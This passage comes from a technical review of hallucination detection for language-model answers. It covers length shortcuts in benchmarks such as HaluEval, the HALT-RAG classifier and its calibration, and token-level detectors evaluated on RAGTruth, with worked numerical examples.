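| Question answering | 0.64 |
| Summaries | 0.58 |
| Prose from structured data | 0.40 |

The overall figure is higher than the figure for any single task, so differences between tasks must account for much of it. Dubanowska and colleagues confirmed that the model's internals contain the information needed to tell tasks apart. A simple classifier trained on them recognised the data-to-prose task perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

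Detectors trained on RAGTruth also failed on SQuAD. A linear classifier on Llama-2-7B's activations fell from an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.51, and ReDeEP, with settings chosen on RAGTruth, fell to 0.52. These detectors use activations, but detectors that use wording could fail in the same way, since tasks often differ in the length and layout of their answers. A detector could also improve its score by recognising one model's style instead of the errors themselves, because annotators found errors in 46% of the summaries from Llama-2-7B and only 22% of those from Llama-3-8B.

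Pooling tasks can reverse the apparent effect of length. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied the wording of questions instead of answers, using 369,837 questions from 13 datasets and GPT-4o as the answering model. Across all the data, longer questions had a lower risk of a wrong answer (correlation −0.27), but among open-ended questions the risk rose with length. When the model only had to extract the answer from a text, the risk stayed low at every length.

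Watson and colleagues guarded against such effects by comparing questions of similar length and by repeating their analysis, leaving out one dataset each time. The strongest cues were still associated with risk in the same direction. An unspecific question had about 2.4 times the odds of falling into a higher risk category, and an answerable one had about a third of the odds.

#### Length as a rival detector

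*The Illusion of Progress* measured how well length does by itself when models answer short factual questions without supplied evidence. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were correct. The researchers used the length of one answer, and the average and standard deviation of the lengths of ten sampled answers. The figures are averages over three datasets:

| Score | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
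|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length among ten answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer predicted hallucinations better than perplexity and almost as well as semantic entropy, which needs ten extra answers and an NLI model. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The researchers suggest that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, or that one mistake leads to others. Refusals are another possible explanation, since the study counts them as hallucinations and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a two-word name.

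Some detectors' scores also correlate strongly with answer length. For EigenScore, which measures how much the internal representations of several answers vary, the correlation was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For perplexity, the correlation was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so correcting for length could raise its score with one model and lower it with the other.

*The Illusion of Progress* concludes from these correlations that sophisticated methods mainly capture length. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because when a model lacks the answer, its responses may be both longer and less consistent with each other. Length would then rise together with a score that does measure uncertainty. Semantic entropy also slightly outperformed average length with both models, by 0.05 and 0.02.

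A further experiment shows how automatic labels can create a length effect. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no facts, and labelled the results with ROUGE-L. On questions from Google searches, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after four repetitions. ROUGE-L penalises extra words in the same way as the F1 rule in the GraphRAG study. A four-word answer that contains a two-word reference scores 4/6, or 0.67, and passes the threshold of 0.3. Five copies of it have 20 words and score 4/22, or 0.18, so the label changes to "wrong".

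#### Matching by length

One way to test for this shortcut is to pair each unsupported answer with a supported one of the same length. Length then has an AUROC of about 0.5 by design. If another feature still ranks the answers well, it must contain information that length doesn't. Ansari and Agrahari matched lengths this way in their perplexity experiment. For surface cues, the pairs should also come from the same task and the same generating model. Otherwise, punctuation or layout could still reveal which task or model an answer came from.

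The GraphRAG study and *Beyond ROUGE* didn't match answers this way. Matching would be especially informative for the GraphRAG detector, because its labelling rule favours short answers. If the 0.18 gain from surface cues disappeared among answers of equal length, most of it probably came from that rule. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend two related checks: comparing a detector with naive rules that use only features of the dataset, and testing it on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

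Matching removes the shortcuts, but it also removes length as a signal, which can be a legitimate warning about a whole answer. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. An editor with limited time could reasonably check the longest answers first, but would still have to compare their claims with the evidence to find the errors.

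## Entailment and word overlap in one calibrated classifier: HALT-RAG

The detector in *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) compares a finished answer with the text that should support it, using entailment probabilities, word overlap and length. A classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature, whereas Sinha gave three scores equal weight.

### From windows to features

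HALT-RAG splits the source text and the answer into non-overlapping 320-token windows. Two language models, roberta-large-mnli and microsoft/deberta-v3-large, score each pair of a source window and an answer window. A 900-token article has three windows and a 100-token summary fits in one, so each model scores three pairs.

The classifier needs the same number of features for every answer, however long the article is, so the program reduces each model's probabilities to their maximum and mean. For example, entailment probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.10 become a maximum of 0.95 and a mean of 0.36.

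The window size looks sensible. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) had an NLI model check summaries against different amounts of each article. AUROC was highest, at 0.629, with the first 1,600 characters (about 329 tokens). It was 0.567 with half as much text and 0.577 with twice as much.

They did better still, at 0.683, by checking each sentence of the summary against every part of the article, but this took about twenty times as many model runs. HALT-RAG doesn't split a short summary into sentences, so one wrong detail shares a window with all the correct ones. It can also miss support that is split between two windows.

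The remaining features are the lengths of the two texts, the ratio of those lengths, and two measures of word overlap, ROUGE-L and Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined.

### How a linear score explains a flag

HALT-RAG multiplies each feature $x_k$ by a learned weight $w_k$ and adds the results to a constant $b$:

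$$s = b + \sum_k w_k x_k$$

For summaries and dialogue, Goswami and Kurra find the weights by logistic regression, which converts the score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For question answering, they use a linear support vector classifier. They fit its boundary to leave the widest gap between supported and unsupported examples, and its score isn't a probability.

Users can break a linear score into its parts. Suppose the weights are −3 for entailment, 2 for contradiction, −1 for word overlap and 0.1 for each word in the claim, with a constant of 1. These weights are invented. The table treats each claim about the Velm Bridge as a separate answer and reuses its earlier overlap and NLI probabilities:

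| Claim | Entailment | Contradiction | Overlap | Length | Score | Probability of being unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opened in 1931 | −2.91 | 0.02 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −2.39 | 0.08 |
| B: shut for repairs in 1979 | −2.40 | 0.10 | −0.33 | 0.7 | −0.93 | 0.28 |
| C: 421 metres long | −0.06 | 1.90 | −0.67 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.94 |
| D: Moe designed the town hall | −0.12 | 0.12 | −0.50 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
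| E: country's finest bridge | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 0.84 |

C scores 5.06 higher than A. Weaker entailment accounts for 2.85 of the difference, contradiction for 1.88 and lower overlap for 0.33, so it is worth checking the passage for a statement that conflicts with C. D scores 3.49 higher than A, with 2.79 from weaker entailment and only 0.10 from contradiction, so the passage probably doesn't mention a town hall.

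Real weights can be harder to interpret because HALT-RAG has several entailment features that tend to rise and fall together, and training may give a large weight to one and almost none to another. Adding up the contributions of related features gives a more reliable explanation.

### Out-of-fold training and calibration

Classifiers usually do better on examples they trained on, so scoring those examples would make the results look too good. Goswami and Kurra therefore divide the data into five parts, train a classifier on four and score the fifth. They repeat this until every example has an out-of-fold score, meaning one from a classifier that didn't train on it.

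A second step turns these scores into calibrated probabilities. For question answering, the researchers use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $c$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+c)}}$$

If $a = 2$ and $c = -0.5$, a score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.38 and a score of 1 becomes 0.82.

For summaries and dialogue, HALT-RAG uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the examples by score and averages neighbouring labels that break this rule. Suppose five examples, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means unsupported. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so both become 0.5, and the calibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data because it can assign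 extreme probabilities based on very few examples, such as the probability of 1 based on two examples here.

The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed shares was 0.011 for summaries, 0.005 for question answering and 0.013 for dialogue. Goswami and Kurra describe fitting the calibration curve to the same out-of-fold scores on which they report results, which would make these gaps look too small. Isotonic regression fitted this way should leave a gap of almost exactly zero. In the example, one of the two answers with a probability of 0.5 is unsupported, so the gap is zero. The reported gaps are small but not zero, so the actual procedure may differ from the description.

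Calibration also depends on how common unsupported answers are. About half the examples in this test are unsupported. If only 5% of answers were unsupported and nothing else changed, a predicted probability of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) would be too high. Dividing the odds by 19 corrects for the lower rate and gives a probability of 0.17.

### Results on three tasks

Goswami and Kurra tested HALT-RAG on HaluEval's summarization, question answering and dialogue tasks. For each task, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 that kept precision at or above 70%. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

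| Task | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.776 | 71% | 85% | 34% | 0.377 |
| Question answering | 0.979 | 98% | 97% | 1.6% | 0.395 |
| Dialogue | 0.739 | 71% | 78% | 32% | 0.421 |

The results for summaries and dialogue are modest, since flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67. If 50 of 1,000 summaries were unsupported, the detector would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 327 of the other 950.

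The thresholds are below 0.5 because of how F1 is calculated. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of unsupported answers. Flagging one more answer with a probability $p$ of being unsupported adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if $p$ is more than half the current F1. For summaries, half of F1 is 0.39, close to the chosen threshold. For dialogue it is 0.37, but a threshold that low would probably have reduced precision below 70%.

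#### Abstaining on uncertain answers

HALT-RAG can also decline to judge an answer when its probability is neither clearly high nor clearly low. This is called abstention, and a person can then check the remaining answers. Abstaining on about a tenth of the examples had these effects:

| Task | Share judged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 89.4% | 0.712 to 0.798 | 0.776 to 0.782 |
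| Question answering | 90.6% | 0.984 to 0.998 | 0.979 to 0.980 |
| Dialogue | 90.2% | 0.706 to 0.783 | 0.739 to 0.724 |

Abstention can't account for all of the gain in precision. The figures for summaries imply that recall fell from 85% to 77% among the summaries that the detector still judged. Of 1,000 summaries, half of them unsupported, the detector originally missed 74. After it set aside 106, it must have missed at least 92, even if every summary it set aside was unsupported. Setting summaries aside can't create new misses, so the detector must also have used a stricter threshold for flagging. Goswami and Kurra mention a stricter threshold, but they don't report what it would achieve without abstention.

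### What each feature contributes

To measure the value of each kind of feature, Goswami and Kurra removed them one at a time on a development set of summaries:

| Version | F1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.768 | |
| Without entailment | 0.723 | −4.5 |
| Without contradiction | 0.747 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa as the only NLI model | 0.750 | −1.8 |
| Without length and overlap | 0.755 | −1.3 |

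The larger loss without entailment makes sense because low entailment can reveal both contradicted and baseless claims, while high contradiction reveals only contradicted ones. Of the 10,000 unsupported summaries in HaluEval, 3,824 came from an instruction to contradict the article, and the other 6,176 came from instructions to add information that the article didn't establish. The researchers give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could partly be chance.

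#### Was the second model trained for entailment?

Microsoft's *DeBERTaV3*, the official page for microsoft/deberta-v3-large, lists it as a model for filling in missing words, and it isn't an NLI classifier. The page reports 91.8% accuracy on MNLI, but only after further training, for which it supplies a separate script. A program that loads the original model as a three-label classifier normally adds a final layer with random weights, so the resulting "entailment probability" would be arbitrary.

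The ablation suggests that Goswami and Kurra used a version of DeBERTa trained on NLI and gave the wrong name for it. F1 was 0.750 with DeBERTa as the only NLI model and 0.723 without entailment probabilities from either model, even though the classifier still had RoBERTa's contradiction probabilities in the second case. Without NLI training, DeBERTa's outputs would be arbitrary, and it would be strange for them to produce the higher score.

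This evidence is indirect, and a version already trained on NLI is the better choice for rebuilding the detector. Galimzianova and colleagues, for example, started from a DeBERTa-V3-large model trained on five NLI datasets.

### How HaluEval's wrong answers differ from its right ones

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) started with existing questions, conversations and news summaries. They gave ChatGPT the source text and the right answer and told it to write a plausible wrong one. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers for each example, one from a single long instruction and one from an instruction given in stages, and then picked the more plausible. This produced 10,000 wrong answers for each of the three tasks.

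For question answering, the instructions described four kinds of mistake: contradicting the source or inventing facts, misunderstanding the question, reasoning badly, and being too general or too specific. Just over half of the wrong answers, 5,102, are meant to be of the last kind. For example, an overly general answer about when the Velm Bridge opened might be "in the twentieth century", which the passage supports. The instructions also required a factual error, but ChatGPT may not always have included one. Li, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the generated examples still need quality control.

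ChatGPT was supposed to add only about five words to the right answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that right answers averaged 2.3 words and wrong ones 11.2. They trained a logistic regression on six properties of the answer:

- whether it opens with a negation;
- how many negations it contains;
- how much it hedges;
- its word count;
- the average length of its words;
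- the share of its words that are different.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.973 without the question or the evidence. The same method reached 0.971 on the 10,000 of these examples that HaluBench, another benchmark, reuses.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that choosing the shorter answer in each pair finds the right one 95.9% of the time. People wrote the right answers and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so vocabulary also predicts the label. A classifier that used only the counts of each word in an answer reached an AUROC of 0.966. When shown a question and one answer, ChatGPT identified its own kind of error with only 62.6% accuracy.

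HALT-RAG uses length as a feature, so it can learn this shortcut. The difference in length is a simpler explanation for its near-perfect result on question answering than the one Goswami and Kurra give, which is that the examples are short and self-contained, with little ambiguity. They didn't test question answering without the length and overlap features, so the F1 of 0.979 is weak evidence that the detector recognises missing support.

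This shortcut could cause false alarms for users. Suppose the classifier learned a weight of 0.5 per word. "The Velm Bridge is 412 metres long" has five more words than "412 metres", which adds 2.5 to its score. If the other features stayed the same, its predicted odds of being unsupported would be about 12 times as high, although both answers are correct.

Length may also affect the result for dialogue, because Li and Papalexakis found that HaluEval's wrong responses are longer there too. On summaries, HALT-RAG lost only 1.3 points without its length and overlap features, so it depends less on them for that task. There is no such test for dialogue.

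TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, advises researchers not to use HaluEval. A better test for HALT-RAG would use pairs in which the wrong text is a small edit of the right one, as in VitaminC. HALT-RAG would then have to recognise a change such as 412 to 421 without relying on differences in length.

### Why an imitation of HALT-RAG did much worse

Sinha tested a detector modelled on HALT-RAG, and it wrongly flagged 57% of HaluEval's supported answers (confidence interval 46% to 68%). HALT-RAG's own false positive rate on question answering was 1.6%. The detectors and thresholds were different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

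Sinha's version combined two NLI models. Sinha doesn't mention length or overlap features, or a classifier trained on labelled answers. Sinha set the threshold to catch 95% of unsupported answers, and it caught 93%. HALT-RAG chose its thresholds to get a high F1 instead.

Sinha doesn't say which HaluEval task this was. If it was summaries or dialogue, there is little conflict. HALT-RAG wrongly flagged 34% of supported summaries while catching 85% of unsupported ones, and raising its recall to 93% would increase its false alarms. If it was question answering, the labelled examples probably explain most of the difference, because they let HALT-RAG learn how HaluEval's right and wrong answers differ in form.

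Faujdar and Kadvani show that in HaluEval's question answering task, higher overlap with the source suggests a wrong answer. Most detectors treat low overlap as the warning sign, and a fixed rule of that kind can fail here. ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 0.817 when they treated high overlap as the warning sign, and it would have had 0.183 under the usual rule.

Answer length can produce this reversal. If a passage has 100 distinct words, a correct two-word answer taken from it has a Jaccard similarity of 2/100, or 0.02. A wrong answer with 11 distinct words, eight of them from the passage, has a similarity of 8/103, or 0.08. The wrong answer scores higher because it is longer and shares more words with the passage.

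The NLI model also wrongly flagged very short correct answers such as "two", which give it little to compare with the passage. Unlike a fixed average, a trained classifier can compensate by treating short answers as safer and reversing the weight on overlap.

Faujdar and Kadvani fixed the direction of each score in advance, then used 1,000 labelled examples per task to choose a threshold and the balance between embedding similarity and entailment. Their F1 scores were 0.792 for question answering, 0.694 for dialogue and 0.518 for summaries, all below HALT-RAG's. The gaps were largest in question answering, where length is very informative, and in summaries, where their NLI model received only the first 800 characters of each article.

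The reversed direction doesn't help on every task. On summaries, BERTScore was nearly useless either way, with an AUROC of 0.469 when Faujdar and Kadvani treated higher similarity as a warning sign and 0.532 when they treated it as reassuring. A weight learned on one task therefore needs a new test before use on another.

### Learning from supported answers alone

An anomaly detector learns what supported answers usually look like and flags unusual ones, so it doesn't need labelled errors. *Fast, High-Recall Hallucination Flagging in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis proposal from LMU Munich, takes this approach but has no results.

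The proposal has four groups of features:

- generation uncertainty, from token entropy and margins;
- semantic stability, or how much an answer changes when the prompt changes slightly;
- retrieval support, from entailment and from names or numbers missing from the evidence;
- linguistic cues, such as overconfident phrasing, precise numbers without support and self-contradiction.

Retrieval alignment and entailment share a group, while token probabilities and changes between answers each have their own. The detector should need at most one extra language model call.

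The planned detector is an Isolation Forest, a collection of trees that split examples at random. Each tree picks a feature and a random cut between its lowest and highest values, then repeats this within each part. Unusual examples end up alone after fewer cuts. If five answers have 5, 6, 7, 8 and 40 words, the first cut on length has a 91% chance of separating the 40-word answer from the rest.

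The anomaly score depends on $h$, the average number of cuts needed to isolate an example, and $c(n)$, the average expected for a sample of $n$ examples:

$$\text{score} = 2^{-h/c(n)}$$

For 256 examples, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. An example that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only four scores 0.76.

Unlike HALT-RAG's classifier, the forest can't learn which features indicate missing support. It may flag an answer because the entailment probability is unusually high, or because the answer's length is unusual for reasons unrelated to the evidence. It might not avoid HaluEval's shortcut either. After training on right answers that average 2.3 words, it would probably flag most 11-word answers.

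The second stage of the plan adds weak labels, which are easy to produce but sometimes wrong. It labels a claim as a suspected error if an NLI model finds no support for it, or if two or three sampled answers disagree. The proposed method is positive-unlabeled learning, which trains on these suspected errors and a large unlabelled set that may contain both supported and unsupported answers.

Weak labels can contain errors from the tools that produced them. If the NLI model fails to infer that 1979 falls between 1978 and 1980, it will label claim B unsupported. Because the detector uses the same model's entailment score as a feature, it can learn to repeat the error. A separate set of 100 to 200 human-labelled examples is meant as a check.

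That set would also help choose a threshold that catches at least 90% of unsupported answers, possibly by conformal prediction. If 50 of the 200 examples were unsupported, the threshold would be the fifth-lowest of their 50 scores, so a few wrong labels could move it substantially. Conformal prediction's guarantee wouldn't cover answers from a new subject area or a different language model, and the LMU proposal includes tests of both.

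## Overlap, entailment and surprisal scored token by token on RAGTruth

HALT-RAG gives one probability for a whole answer, so a user who gets a warning still has to find the claim that caused it. Other detectors score every word. To train them, researchers need answers in which people have marked the words that the evidence doesn't support, and RAGTruth is the main source of these.

### How people labelled RAGTruth

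*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 model answers on three tasks: summarising news articles, answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, and writing overviews of restaurants and bars from a structured record and up to three customer reviews. Six models answered every prompt: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Annotators found unsupported text in 14% of GPT-4's answers and 66% of Mistral-7B's.

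Two annotators independently labelled every unsupported span in each answer as a conflict or baseless information, and as evident or subtle. If a restaurant is listed as not taking reservations, an answer with the claim that it does contains an evident conflict. If a review praises the happy hour and the answer adds that it runs daily from 4 to 7 pm, the hours are subtle baseless information. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans, and a third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably.

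Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, counted the unsupported tokens of each type in the test set of 2,700 answers. The last two columns come from their counts:

| Task | Answers in RAGTruth | Answers with an unsupported span | Baseless share of unsupported tokens | Conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29% | 92% | 8% |
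| Overviews from records | 6,198 | 69% | 51% | 49% |
| News summaries | 5,658 | 30% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 17,790 | 43% | 69% | 31% |

Subtle conflicts are very rare, at less than 1% of unsupported tokens.

The labels show whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Niu and colleagues marked 13.5% of the spans as possibly true but not mentioned in the source. In a further 11.5%, the model treated a missing value in a record as a "no". Users who don't count such cases as errors can leave them out.

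### Thirty-three numbers for each word

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes a detector that calculates 33 features for each word of an answer, which the paper calls a token. A word counts as unsupported if more than half of its characters lie inside a marked span.

Twenty features come from the text alone. They include the word's length and position, whether it is a number, and whether the word, or the two- or three-word sequence it belongs to, occurs in the source. Several summarise the words around it. For claim D about the Velm Bridge, ignoring capitals, three of the features are:

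| | Moe | also | designed | the | town | hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs in the passage | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Share of words so far that don't | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Consecutive words that don't | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Seven features come from an NLI model, which compares each sentence of the answer with the first 400 words of the source. All the words in a sentence get the same entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities. The other four features measure how these probabilities change through the answer. One of them, for example, is the highest contradiction probability over a window of ten words.

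The last six features come from TinyLlama, a small language model that wrote none of the answers. The main one is based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so a word with probability 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.9 and one with probability 0.97 has a surprisal of 0.03. The others include the entropy at the word's position and the word's rank among the possible continuations.

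A small recurrent network then processes the features in both directions, so each word's score can depend on the words before and after it. Because the detector needs only the source and the answer, it also works on text from closed models.

### Why neighbouring words help

Unsupported words in RAGTruth come in runs. The word after an unsupported word is also unsupported with probability 0.902, while the word after a supported word begins a new unsupported span with probability 0.006. The median unsupported span is five words long.

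If a word's own features give no evidence about whether it is supported, its chance of being unsupported is 5.6%, the overall rate in the dataset. If the previous word has a 50% chance of being unsupported, this word's chance rises to $0.5 \times 0.902 + 0.5 \times 0.006$, or about 45%.

Assigning labels to all the words of a text together, so that each label can depend on its neighbours, is called sequence labelling. Itkin's network learns the dependence from examples. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, write it as an explicit formula, which they apply after a classifier has given each token a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. If $z_i$ is 1 for an unsupported token and 0 for a supported one, the probability of a whole sequence of labels is

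$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{T} \phi_i(z_i) \prod_{i=1}^{T-1} \rho(z_i, z_{i+1})$$

Here $\phi_i(1) = s_i$ and $\phi_i(0) = 1 - s_i$. The factor $\rho$ is $p$ if two neighbouring labels are the same and $1-p$ if they differ. The smoothed score of a token is the total probability of the sequences in which its label is 1.

In claim D, suppose "the" scores 0.3 because it is a common word that also occurs in the passage, and its neighbours "designed" and "town" each score 0.9. If $p = 0.9$ and we consider only these three words, the weight for "unsupported" is $0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.202$. The weight for "supported" is $0.7 \times (0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9)^2 = 0.023$. The smoothed score for "the" is therefore $0.202/0.225$, or 0.90, and the detector flags the whole phrase.

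The same smoothing can hide an isolated error. If "421" in claim C scores 0.7 and the words on either side score 0.1, smoothing lowers its score to 0.10. Furumai and colleagues use $p = 0.993$ for individual tokens, which smooths even more strongly. About a tenth of RAGTruth's unsupported spans are one word long, and a swapped number or name is a typical case. Itkin's network could learn to make an exception for numbers, but the paper doesn't report results by span length, which would show whether it does.

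To find out how much the order of the words matters, Itkin trained four models on the same features. The table gives the average AUROC for individual words over ten training runs:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one word at a time | 0.730 |
| Larger network, one word at a time | 0.765 |
| Recurrent network, words in random order | 0.791 |
| Recurrent network, words in their real order | 0.840 |

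The recurrent network beats logistic regression by 0.110, but only 0.049 of this comes from word order. The rest comes from the ability to learn more complex rules and from having the whole answer available. The comparison may understate the value of context, because 12 of the 33 features already summarise nearby or earlier words, and logistic regression benefits from those too.

### Most of the result comes from the text features

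The paper presents combining text, entailment and surprisal as essential, and states that no single signal has an AUROC above 0.641. In one training run, however, the recurrent network reached 0.832 with the text features alone and 0.845 with all 33.

Both figures can be right because "signal" in the first statement means a single feature used without training. A measure of falling entailment scored 0.641, the NLI model's contradiction probability 0.639, the share of new words so far 0.616, overlap with the source 0.597, and TinyLlama's entropy 0.551. The 0.832 came from a network that combines twenty text features and follows them from word to word. Combining features also helped logistic regression, but less. Its AUROC reached 0.702 with the text features and 0.730 with the other thirteen added.

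Entailment and surprisal together therefore add 0.013 to the recurrent network's AUROC. The full detector's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.007, so one pair of runs can't establish a difference this small. Three other networks also gained 0.002 to 0.019 from the extra features, so they probably do help slightly. Itkin didn't test the network with entailment or surprisal alone, so we don't know how close either would come to 0.832.

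The design also limited what the NLI model could detect. News articles from the larger of RAGTruth's two sources average 648 words, and the model received only the first 400. The restaurant records are lists of fields and values, unlike the sentences that NLI models learn from. A single score for the whole sentence also can't show which word is wrong. The small gain from entailment in this detector therefore doesn't show that entailment adds little in general. TinyLlama's weak results fit earlier findings that a substitute model's probabilities provide little information about text from another model.

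The text features may partly detect a model's style. When Itkin trained and tested on only the four open models, without GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.819. The GPT models make far fewer errors, so a detector that recognises their writing can rank their words as safe without checking them. The smaller training set could also explain the drop.

### Why an AUROC of 0.84 comes with an F1 of 0.24

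The run with an AUROC of 0.845 had an F1 of only 0.242. Across ten similar runs, recall averaged 65.4% and precision 15.8%, so about five in six flagged words were supported.

Among 1,000 words with 56 unsupported ones, those rates mean that the detector catches 37 and wrongly flags about 195 of the other 944. That is a false positive rate of 21%, which is unremarkable for an AUROC of 0.84. If half of the words were unsupported, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 76% and an F1 of 0.70. The AUROC would still be 0.84, since it doesn't depend on the share of unsupported words. (In the test set the share is closer to 4%, going by Ogasa and Arase's counts, which would put the false positive rate at about 15%.)

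After training on RAGTruth, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.634 on PsiloQA, where 53% of the words are unsupported. That was much worse than its AUROC on RAGTruth, but its F1 of 0.709 was almost three times as high. Flagging every word would give an F1 of 0.69 on PsiloQA and about 0.11 on RAGTruth.

The usual threshold of 0.5 also lowers F1. Training weights each unsupported word about 17 times as heavily as a supported one because unsupported words are rare. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a real probability $p$ for which $17p = 1 - p$, or about 5.6%. As with HALT-RAG, flagging a word improves F1 only if its probability is more than half the current F1, or about 12% here. A higher threshold should therefore give a better F1 from the same ranking.

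### Conflicts are harder to find than baseless additions

Itkin doesn't report results by type of error, but two other detectors tested on RAGTruth show large differences between types. Ogasa and Arase's detector runs each finished answer through Llama-3-8B and measures how much attention each token receives from later tokens and how widely attention spreads. A sequence labeller then processes these features.

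Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, instead hide one token of the answer at a time. A network trained on RAGTruth processes the source and the rest of the answer, and computes an embedding for the gap. If no token in the source has a similar embedding, the detector flags the hidden token. The table gives recall for evident errors:

| Detector | Task | Baseless information | Conflicts |
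|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and Arase | Question answering | 88% | 14% |
| Yamada and Arase | News summaries | 50% | 17% |
| Ogasa and Arase | Question answering | 74% | 4% |
| Ogasa and Arase | News summaries | 47% | 16% |
| Ogasa and Arase | Overviews from records | 51% | 65% |

Yamada and Arase attribute the low recall for conflicts to their scoring method. A conflict usually has closely related text in the source, which makes the hidden token look well supported. If a program hides "421" in claim C, it finds "412" in almost the same surroundings. In one real case, the source said that a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws, and the answer said that it had urged them. The detector correctly matched the two verbs but gave the match a high score, so it accepted the answer's verb as supported.

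The last row of the table is an exception. Conflicts make up half of the unsupported tokens in the restaurant overviews, so the detector had many more examples to learn from. Niu and colleagues also found that many errors in this task involved times and yes/no attributes, whose patterns may be easier to recognise.

Itkin's text features probably miss many conflicts too, because they depend heavily on words that are not in the passage. Every word of "The bridge opened in 1980" is in the passage, so only its word pairs and triples would look unusual.

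### Other models, another dataset and blurred edges

Itkin also tested the detector on answers from each of RAGTruth's six models after training it on answers from the other five. The average AUROC fell by under 4%, from 0.840 to 0.808, and was lowest on GPT-4, at 0.781. All six models date from 2023 and answered the same kinds of prompt, so the test doesn't show how the detector would do on current models or other tasks.

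Changing the dataset reduced performance more. Training on PsiloQA and testing on RAGTruth gave an AUROC of 0.744, compared with 0.634 in the opposite direction. Itkin concludes that a small dataset with many marked errors trains a better detector than a large one with few. But the two figures come from different test sets, and PsiloQA may be harder. Unlike RAGTruth's, its errors came from models that answered without seeing the source passage. A fair test would vary the density of errors within one dataset.

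The detector is also imprecise about where an error begins, locating the start to within three words for only 30% of spans. Averaged over many spans, its score was already about 0.45 just before the first unsupported word and then rose slowly to 0.65, but TinyLlama's entropy jumped at the first word, as Snel and Oh would predict. Relying on neighbouring words helps the detector keep flagging a long span but makes its boundaries less precise, so a user who reads only the flagged words might check the wrong part of a sentence.

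### LettuceDetect and which figures can be compared

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) fine-tunes ModernBERT, a 396-million-parameter language model that reads text in both directions, to process the words themselves rather than features calculated from them. The model takes the source, question and answer together and outputs the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. LettuceDetect then joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into spans.

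Measured by the characters that predicted and marked spans have in common, LettuceDetect had a precision of 65%, a recall of 54% and an F1 of 0.589. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B had an F1 of 0.527, and GPT-4 Turbo, prompted but not specially trained, had 0.283. Itkin's detector has a span F1 of 0.394, but the paper doesn't explain the calculation. Kovács and Recski had to write their own scoring program because Niu and colleagues hadn't published one, so span F1 figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

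The table collects results that have at least their unit of measurement in common:

| Measure | Task | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for words or tokens | All three | Itkin | 0.840 |
| | Question answering | Itkin | 0.887 |
| | Question answering | CORTEX | 0.924 to 0.937 |
| Span F1 | All three | LettuceDetect | 0.589 |
| | All three | Itkin | 0.394 |
| | Question answering | LettuceDetect | 0.644 |
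| | Question answering | Yamada and Arase | 0.548 |
| | News summaries | LettuceDetect | 0.446 |
| | News summaries | Yamada and Arase | 0.403 |

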